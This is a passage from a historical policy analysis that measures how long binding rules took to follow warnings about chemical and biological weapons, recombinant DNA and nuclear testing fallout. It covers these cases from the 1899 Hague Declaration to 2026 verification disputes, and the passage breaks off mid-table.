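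On 25 November 1969, between the British proposal and the Soviet change of mind, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers had told him that the weapons added little for a country with nuclear arms, and that American research might show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A later president could have reversed this policy, so it counts as a voluntary halt and not as the binding rule that ends the measurement. But it made agreement much easier, because one of the two largest military powers had already decided to give up the weapons a treaty would ban.

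States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, about 48 years after the League's report, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975, about 51 years after the report. Signing began less than four years after the British proposal, which is fast for a disarmament treaty. The chemical talks took three times as long from their formal start, largely because the governments involved insisted on a way to detect violations.

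### A ban without inspectors

The BWC bans the development, production and possession of biological agents that have no peaceful justification. It gave members nine months to destroy what they had. It created no inspectorate and did not require members to declare stockpiles. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. The negotiators accepted this partly because they thought the weapons were too useless to be worth cheating for.

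The Soviet government helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official records. But in the early 1970s, around the time the treaty opened for signature, it began a large expansion of its own biological weapons program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases.

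Outsiders had one good chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons program, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the case in 1980, but no inspector had the right to visit the city, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, provided the evidence that changed minds. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention made the program illegal.

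That admission, along with the discovery of an Iraqi program after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded members to try to add inspections. A negotiating group began work in 1995. By 2001 its chairman had a nearly complete protocol that would require states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations if someone made an accusation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no amendment could fix it. The negotiations ended, and a conference that December broke up without agreeing on what to do next.

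The American objections had some force. A state can hide a biological weapons program in a few rooms, using the same fermenters as a vaccine maker, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in hours and regrow it from a vial. Inspectors might therefore clear a guilty state while exposing the trade secrets of innocent companies. Supporters of the protocol replied that inspection did not have to be perfect to be useful. A program the size of Biopreparat, with whole towns and production plants, would have been very hard to explain to inspectors. The Soviet case supports their argument for large programs but has little bearing on small ones, which advances in biology have made easier.

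### An early date is not the same as protection

The table shows how long each rule took to enter into force, counting from the 1915 gas attack at Ypres for chemical weapons and from the League of Nations' 1924 report for biological weapons.

| Rule | In force | Lag in years | What it banned | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration | 4 September 1900 | −14.6 | Firing gas shells at other parties | None |
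| Treaty of Versailles | 10 January 1920 | 4.7 | German production, possession and import of gas | By the victors, until 1927 |
| Geneva Protocol (gas) | 8 February 1928 | 12.8 | Use in war against other parties | None |
| Geneva Protocol (germs) | 8 February 1928 | About 4 | Use in war against other parties | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 26 March 1975 | About 51 | Development, production and possession | None |
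| Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 April 1997 | 82.0 | Development, production, possession and use | By a permanent body |

The 1899 Hague declaration against asphyxiating gases was a treaty obligation in force for every army at Ypres, but it did not prevent gas attacks. By the definitions used for CFCs, the first binding rule on chemical weapons came about 15 years before they became a problem. Including that figure in an average with other hazards would make regulation look faster than it was.

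The American aerosol bans also came before any visible harm from CFCs, and they worked. A manufacturer that kept using CFCs would have faced its own country's courts, and it had substitutes to sell, but an army that gave up gas in 1915 had no court to protect it if the enemy did not do the same. Wartime rules for governments depend on what each side believes about the other, and a written rule alone does little to change those beliefs. Inspection can change them, because a state can give up its weapons with less fear if it has a good chance of learning that a rival has kept some.

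This is the main reason to keep a ban on use separate from a verified ban on possession. A ban on use leaves the weapons in place and is tested only in war, when a breach is already a disaster. A ban on possession is meant to remove them before a war, but without verification it can leave the countries that obey it worse off. The United States destroyed its biological arsenal while the Soviet Union was building a larger one. For chemical weapons, it makes sense to report both the 12.8 years to a ban on use and the 82 years to a verified ban on possession. For biological weapons, the 51-year figure is the time to an unverified ban. A verified ban still does not exist 102 years after the League's report, so that case is right-censored.

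The early rules still had some value. The word "asphyxiating" passed from the Hague Declaration into the Treaty of Versailles, and Zanders traces a line from there through the Geneva Protocol to both modern conventions. The protocol also gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s. A weak rule can make a stronger one easier to write, though here the stronger one took most of a century.

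### The two conventions in 2025 and 2026

The CWC had 193 members in November 2026. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Most of the inspectors' difficulties now concern what states concealed.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, gave up the stockpile it declared, and kept using chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 has let inspectors back in. In March 2026, however, the head of the OPCW reported that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still open and that more than 100 sites might need a visit (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

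According to the same statement, inspectors had arranged to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when the inspectors arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

Relations have improved since then. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the Assad government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. Verification did not stop Syria from cheating, but it produced a list of specific discrepancies from 2014 onward, far more than the BWC's members had on the Soviet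 Union.

Finding out who used a weapon can also take years. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to blame a Syrian air force helicopter for an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier. Their standing mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria. The OPCW says its staff cannot act on their own initiative over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war.

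The war in Ukraine has raised the same difficulty. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have confirmed tear gas in battlefield samples, and Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian munitions filled with riot-control agents or toxic chemicals since 2022. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

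Some of the chemical shells that Japan's army left in China in 1945 still have not been destroyed, although the CWC requires Japan to destroy them. China says that Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next one, in 2027, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The BWC still has no independent body to inspect its 189 members (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the treaty, covering seven topics that include compliance and verification. At its August 2026 session, the group made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but members remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group had five negotiating days left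 to finish its report for the treaty's 2027 review conference.

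## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 2003

The biologists who were making recombinant DNA were the first to warn about it, and they stopped some of their own experiments before any government asked them to. American scientists with federal grants got rules within two years, and policy writers often cite the case as proof that a new technology can get rules that quickly. Other groups waited much longer, and some of the rules they eventually got dealt with a different hazard.

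### The technique and the fear

A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one, EcoRI, that leaves a short single strand hanging from each cut end. Any two pieces of DNA that EcoRI has cut have matching ends, whatever organisms they came from, so they stick together and another enzyme can seal the join. Biologists usually insert the foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies.

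By 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes* that they and their colleagues soon added genes from an unrelated bacterium and then from a toad.

*E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory strain with a dangerous gene escaped, the gene might spread to people and animals. The most alarming candidate was SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to link SV40 to bacterial genes and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him in June to object, and later described the field as being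 in a "pre-Hiroshima condition". In the autumn Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Fredrickson, who later issued the federal guidelines, gives this account in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He adds that many of the new molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. They kept viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug to protect the mouth.

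Pollack's call was private, so the count does not start with it. In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee. *Science* printed a version of their letter in September 1973. Like the CFC paper of the following year, the letter gave reasoning that other scientists could check but no evidence that harm had occurred.

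### A pause that bound nobody

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Because a branch of the Academy, which advises the US government, endorsed the letter, it is the first official acknowledgement of the hazard and the alternative starting point for the count.

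The moratorium had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers observed it universally. They were probably more willing to comply because the pause covered only some experiments and had a foreseeable end, since the committee had also called for an international meeting early the next year.

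About 150 people attended that meeting at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of the experiment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The riskier experiments also required "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. The conference advised against a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes for toxins.

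Four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium seven months earlier but now wanted it lifted without the statement's categorical restrictions. The next day, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

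### Rules attached to money

The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH (1976) said the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of issue.

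A funding condition like this is a partly binding rule. Breaking it was not illegal, but the NIH could withdraw a grant, and few university laboratories could have carried on without one. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, for example, lost some of his federal funding after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

The guidelines did not bind researchers who took no federal money. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies soon imposed them on the scientists they funded and that most companies chose to comply, so for those companies the guidelines were soft law. Boyer had co-founded one of them, Genentech, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. The familiar figure of two years (1.9 to be exact) is therefore the time from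 the call for a moratorium to a rule that bound only some researchers. Counting from the 1973 letter makes it 2.8 years.

### One city makes the guidelines law

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the first rule that bound everyone doing this research in a given place. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory there for moderately risky experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had a long feud with the university, wanted to ban the research. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend such experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. The suspension delayed the experiments by seven months, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*.

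The citizens' board recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's ban and then unanimously approved the board's rules (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*, 8 February 1977). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required all such experiments in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for them. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory. The ordinance also banned the most hazardous class of experiments, which the NIH guidelines allowed in special facilities.

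Cambridge had a binding rule 3.4 years after the 1973 letter and less than eight months after the NIH guidelines. The council could move quickly partly because the NIH had already written technical standards. It adopted those, added a few of its own, and attached penalties. In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work.

The Cambridge ordinance disproves the claim in the National Library of Medicine's history that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists five other towns and cities that passed rules, along with the states of Maryland and New York. New York's governor had vetoed an earlier bill in the summer of 1977 as a restriction on academic freedom.

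### Why Congress passed nothing

A federal law seemed likely in early 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Some leading scientists also wanted legislation. Maxine Singer, who had helped write the 1973 letter and organize Asilomar, favored a federal law that covered all research regardless of funding. She argued in a letter that it would also prevent a patchwork of state and local rules.

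Spivak and colleagues count 14 separate bills between the 1976 guidelines and the end of 1978. Two major bills, one in each chamber, got through a full committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

New evidence was one reason. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported at the time that several scientists who had raised the alarm had changed their minds and lobbied against the strictest provisions. Meanwhile, the benefits were becoming easier to see. In September 1978, Genentech announced that bacteria had produced human insulin.

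Congress also disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules. There was little dispute about safety standards, since nearly everyone expected a law to adopt the NIH guidelines. Harvard lobbied for an override and withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the override language, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The chairman of the House commerce committee, who was on bad terms with the chairman of the subcommittee responsible for the bill, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) cites the chairmen's animosity as one reason the legislation died. Kennedy put off action on his own bill in September 1977.

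The new evidence probably mattered most. Congress often gets past personal feuds and arguments over federal powers when voters are frightened. But by 1978 the fear was fading and most firms were following the guidelines anyway, so opponents only needed to delay legislation.

In December 1978 the NIH loosened its guidelines and set up a procedure for further changes, which required public notice and a meeting of the advisory committee but no vote in Congress. It used this flexibility to loosen its controls further as the estimated risk fell. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and by July 1981 it had exempted most K-12 work. The parties to the Montreal Protocol later used a similar flexibility to tighten their limits on CFCs.

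That year David Baltimore, another of the Asilomar organizers, and Allan Campbell proposed turning what remained of the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Nearly nine years after the warning, the United States had no general federal law covering privately funded laboratory work. The estimated hazard had shrunk before Congress reached a decision, so there was less left to regulate. In the other unfinished cases, a serious hazard persists while governments fail to act. A forecaster who treats this one as an ordinary right-censored case would make Congress look slower than it was.

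### Britain, Europe and a treaty about trade

Britain made the first national rule in this sequence. Before 1978, researchers notified the authorities of their experiments voluntarily. NZPA's *New rules for genetic biologists* reports that 27 centers gave notice of 100 experiments in the previous year. From 1 August 1978, 4.9 years after the 1973 letter, anyone who intended to carry out genetic manipulation had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The duty applied to companies as well as universities.

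The new duty was modest, since researchers only had to notify the regulator. UK Parliament's *Genetic manipulation* records that an MP, Leo Abse, asked why the regulations did not also control the products of the research. The minister replied that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already let the government protect workers and the public. He had a point, because a researcher who notified the regulator could still break that act by working carelessly.

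The European Community adopted two directives on 23 April 1990. One covered work with genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories, and the other covered the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as planting engineered crops. The directives required governments to pass national laws by 23 October 1991. Britain's *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992* took effect about 15 months late, on 1 February 1993, though earlier British rules applied in the meantime.

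In June 1987, 13.7 years after the warning, the US Department of Agriculture issued the first federal regulations written specifically for engineered organisms. It issued them under existing laws on plant pests, so they bound private firms, but only for organisms that might harm plants.

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. Its main rule requires an exporter to get the importing country's informed consent before the first shipment of living modified organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seeds. Organisms headed for a sealed laboratory are exempt from that procedure, and bulk crops for food or animal feed follow a lighter one. The United States, where the recombinant DNA technique originated, has not joined.

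| Step | Date | Years from the 1973 letter | Years from the 1974 call for a moratorium | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a moratorium | 26 July 1974 | 0.8 | 0 | Nobody |
| Interim NIH rules | 28 February 1975 | 1.4 | 0.6 | US laboratories with federal support |
| NIH guidelines | 23 June 1976 | 2.8 | 1.9 | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors |
| Cambridge ordinance | 7 February 1977 | 3.4 | 2.5 | All such research in one city |
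| British regulations in force | 1 August 1978 | 4.9 | 4.0 | All such research in Britain |
| European directives adopted | 23 April 1990 | 16.6 | 15.7 | Member governments |
| Deadline for European national laws | 23 October 1991 | 18.1 | 17.2 | Laboratories, factories and growers, through national law |
| Cartagena Protocol adopted | 29 January 2000 | 26.4 | 25.5 | Nobody yet |
| Cartagena Protocol in force | 11 September 2003 | 30.0 | 29.1 | States that joined |

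The 1976 guidelines, which told researchers not to release recombinant organisms deliberately, are a better starting point for timing the treaty than 1973. The scientists of 1973 feared that a germ would escape from a laboratory, while the diplomats of 2000 were mainly worried about engineered crops crossing borders and affecting wild species. Counting from the guidelines, the treaty took 27.2 years to enter into force, rather than 30. No treaty sets containment rules for ordinary recombinant DNA laboratories. Most of that work proved safe, so few governments have felt the need for one.

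### How good a model is Asilomar?

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, led the planning of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that he described three competing memories of the original conference in his welcome address. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elite's attempt to avoid outside control.

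In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues for the first view. He credits the scientists with holding back under uncertainty, involving colleagues abroad, inviting the press, and agreeing on rules that let the work continue safely. He suggests that this approach might suit kinds of AI that are widely accessible but potentially very dangerous.

The second view benefits from hindsight, because none of the feared epidemics happened. Fredrickson argues that this should not count against the participants, who could not have known it. When Berg faced the question in a television interview in March 1977, while Congress was considering its bills, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*). The pause halted certain experiments for seven months, which seems reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974. The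 strictest guidelines lasted longer and are harder to defend.

The third view has more support. On the conference's last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government control of their laboratories, which according to Fredrickson made them more determined to reach agreement. Two months later, Kennedy held his first hearing on the subject and complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. But no bill to regulate the research was pending when Berg's committee called for the moratorium, so the threat of legislation cannot explain the pause. It may help explain why the NIH wrote stricter rules than Asilomar had proposed, and why companies followed them although they were not required to.

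Conditions in the field also made self-regulation unusually easy. Berg could invite most of its leading researchers to one conference, and the NIH funded the great majority of American projects, so one agency could turn their agreement into an enforceable condition of funding. Voluntary restraint worked in 1974 partly because a researcher who ignored it would have needed colleagues' approval and a federal grant to get far. Later attempts lacked these advantages. Scientists called for a similar moratorium on editing inheritable genes in human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited. Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance and notes that other researchers knew of the plan and did not stop it.

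The Asilomar agenda was also narrow. The summary statement does not mention biological weapons, and it covers commerce in little more than a sentence about possible problems with large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The list of participants includes scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug maker G. D. Searle. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but the conference made no rules about who would own or profit from the technique. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating, already covered such use.

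These complaints came up again at the anniversary. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian, wrote of the meeting's "dark side" in *Money and murder*, published in *Nature* that month. *Taking responsibility*, another anniversary article, argues that self-regulation modeled on Asilomar may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy for a while but has bred distrust in the long run. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke in 1975, told Michigan Public (2025) that the meeting was supposed to be about dangers but that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

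The organizers of the 2025 meeting invited a wider group, including activists, critics of genetic engineering and members of Indigenous communities, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports. They also put biological weapons and AI on the agenda, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

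## Nuclear testing, 1954 to the present

Like the biologists of 1973, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb warned about their own experiment, but they did so in a secret memo to a few colleagues. Almost nine years passed before an accident made the hazard a public issue.

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, and the radioactive atoms condense on the grains. Coarse grains drop downwind within hours, while the finest can reach the stratosphere and come down months or years later, anywhere in the world. This material, called fallout, includes iodine-131, which gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, and strontium-90, which the body stores in bone because it resembles calcium. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity.

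### What officials knew in 1945

The United States carried out the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. *Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud* (Hirschfelder and Magee, 1945), written at the Los Alamos laboratory a month earlier, estimated where the dust would land. It used measurements from a rehearsal with ordinary explosives to calculate how much radioactivity grains of each size would carry and how fast they would fall from 12,000 feet. In a 30-mile-an-hour wind, grains about a tenth of a millimeter across would land 17.5 to 71 miles away, carrying 18% of the radioactivity. Anyone in their path would be exposed to about 22 roentgens of radiation on the first day. Hirschfelder and Magee saw a "definite danger" that nearby towns would need evacuating, and suggested holding down the soil with concrete and about 750,000 gallons of oil.

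According to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, the army then readied trucks and tents for several hundred people, but would move them only if their total exposure was likely to reach 60 to 100 roentgens. It also had a cover story about gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump. The army evacuated nobody. A few days after the Trinity test, the project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, reported that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard over a band stretching almost 90 miles. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, calculate that the test's fallout reached 46 states within ten days.

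Officials understood local fallout in July 1945, but people outside the project could not read their warnings, so the count does not start there. Some public hints appeared before 1954. In 1949 Julian Webb, a physicist at Kodak, published a paper that traced spots on photographic film to Trinity debris in cardboard packaging. In 1950 Albert Einstein said that a hydrogen bomb could poison the atmosphere. But Webb was writing about damage to film, and Einstein about a weapon that did not yet exist. Counting from July 1945 instead shows how much of the delay was due to secrecy.

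### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. The designers had expected 6 million, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 8 million, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The explosion threw up huge amounts of pulverized coral. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that about five hours later a white powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, where many people took it for snow and some ate it. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but not until two days after the test.

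The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, tried to control what the public learned about Bravo. It failed because a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, had been 14 miles outside the official danger zone. The boat reached port on 14 March with 23 sick men aboard. Japanese newspapers covered the story, and their reports spread worldwide. One crewman died in September. The Navy had drawn the original danger zone to keep spies away, not to protect health, and after the accident the zone became ten times larger. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, held a press conference to calm the public but alarmed it further by saying that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

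Bravo meets the standard for a starting date because its harm was obvious and people could trace it to a test. Counting from the boat's return instead would move the date only two weeks later.

### From a call for a halt to a voluntary pause

On 2 April 1954, a month after the Bravo test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill" on test explosions. He wanted it to begin even if a ban on making and storing nuclear weapons had to wait (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He also asked the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* calls his standstill proposal the first for a test ban agreement.

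The nuclear powers were not interested. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium within the month, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by cheating. When an MP asked in March 1955 whether Britain would support Nehru's proposal, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that the question did not yet arise (Hansard 1955).

In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban as part of a plan for general disarmament. The plan would also have closed all foreign military bases, so the United States was certain to refuse it. Later that year the Soviet Union proposed a separate test ban, but for the next three years the Western powers would accept a ban only alongside other arms controls. The two sides also disagreed about whether a ban needed inspectors. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower in October 1956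 that it did not, because other countries would detect any nuclear explosion. Eisenhower answered that this was true only of the largest weapons.

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They designed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and 10 on ships, with on-site inspections when the instruments could not distinguish an earthquake from a bomb. Their report made a ban look feasible, and formal talks among the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened on 31 October. All three countries stopped testing after two final Soviet tests in the first days of November.

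This pause was soft law with unusually vague terms. Each government set its own conditions in its own statement. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised not to test unless the West did. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

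On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, although neither the United States nor Britain had done so. It began two days later and carried out more than 50 tests by early November, so it had probably been preparing them while the talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the four nuclear powers exploded 178 devices in 1962, which is still the record for a single year.

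The moratorium lasted 34 months, much longer than the biologists' seven-month pause. But the biologists had a funding agency ready to turn their agreement into rules, while the nuclear powers relied only on one another's promises, and the first to break the moratorium gained a military advantage.

### Bombs and earthquakes

An explosion in the air is hard to hide. It makes a flash and a pressure wave, and it leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. A well-buried explosion may leave no sign outside the country except a tremor.

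In principle, seismologists could tell a bomb from an earthquake by the direction in which the ground first moved. A bomb pushes rock outward in every direction, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. But in a small or distant event, the first movement is weak and easily lost in background noise, such as vibration from wind and waves.

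The Geneva experts had results from only one fully contained underground test, a 1957 American test in Nevada. More American tests in October 1958 showed that their method worked less well than they had thought. American officials concluded that reliable monitoring of events below magnitude 4.75 needed more research. Scientists estimated at the time that a 20-kiloton bomb, a little larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima, would produce a signal of roughly that magnitude. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of several hundred. In a 1966 test, a Mississippi salt cavern weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, less than he had predicted but still enough to make a bomb look like a minor tremor.

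Only a site visit could settle a doubtful case, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many visits to allow. The Soviet Union offered up to three a year, while the United States eventually said it could accept seven. They also disputed the size of the area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams, and which tremors would justify a visit.

Scientific uncertainty only partly explains why the talks failed. The negotiators could have banned large underground tests and allowed small ones, as Eisenhower proposed in February 1960. The two sides were getting closer until the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May and the talks collapsed. Soviet leaders believed that inspectors would be spies. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for a partial treaty by promising them a vigorous program of underground tests. Seismology explains why the negotiators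 exempted underground tests, but neither military wanted to stop testing altogether.

### The treaty of 1963

A test ban limited to the air, the oceans and space needed no inspectors, but the Soviet Union had turned down each Western proposal for one. Eisenhower suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did the same in September 1961, and their governments made a fuller offer in 1962.

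The United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war in October 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (Atomic Heritage Foundation). In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections. The two leaders argued over how many until the following spring, when Khrushchev agreed to receive senior negotiators in Moscow. On 2 July 1963 he announced that he would accept a test ban that did not cover underground tests.

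The talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev now ruled out even one inspection and dismissed American assurances that inspectors would not spy. The negotiators finished the partial treaty in ten days. Ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and allows them underground only if no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. To take effect, it needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so no other country could delay it (National Archives, *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*).

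The missile crisis only partly explains the treaty, which followed nine months later. Like the discovery of the ozone hole, the crisis came after years of preparation for an agreement. The experts had met, the negotiators knew each other's positions, and the basic terms had been on offer for four years. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to accept them. It also helped that both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping. Public fear of fallout was growing too, especially after radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes.

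### Testing moves underground

The next table splits the world's known nuclear tests into those before 1963 and those since the start of that year, because the three treaty states carried out none above ground after December 1962. Other tallies differ slightly, depending on what counts as a separate test.

| Countries | Above ground or under water, to 1962 | Above ground or under water, from 1963 | Underground, to 1962 | Underground, from 1963 |
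|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 455 | 0 | 89 | 1,246 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 2 | 158 |
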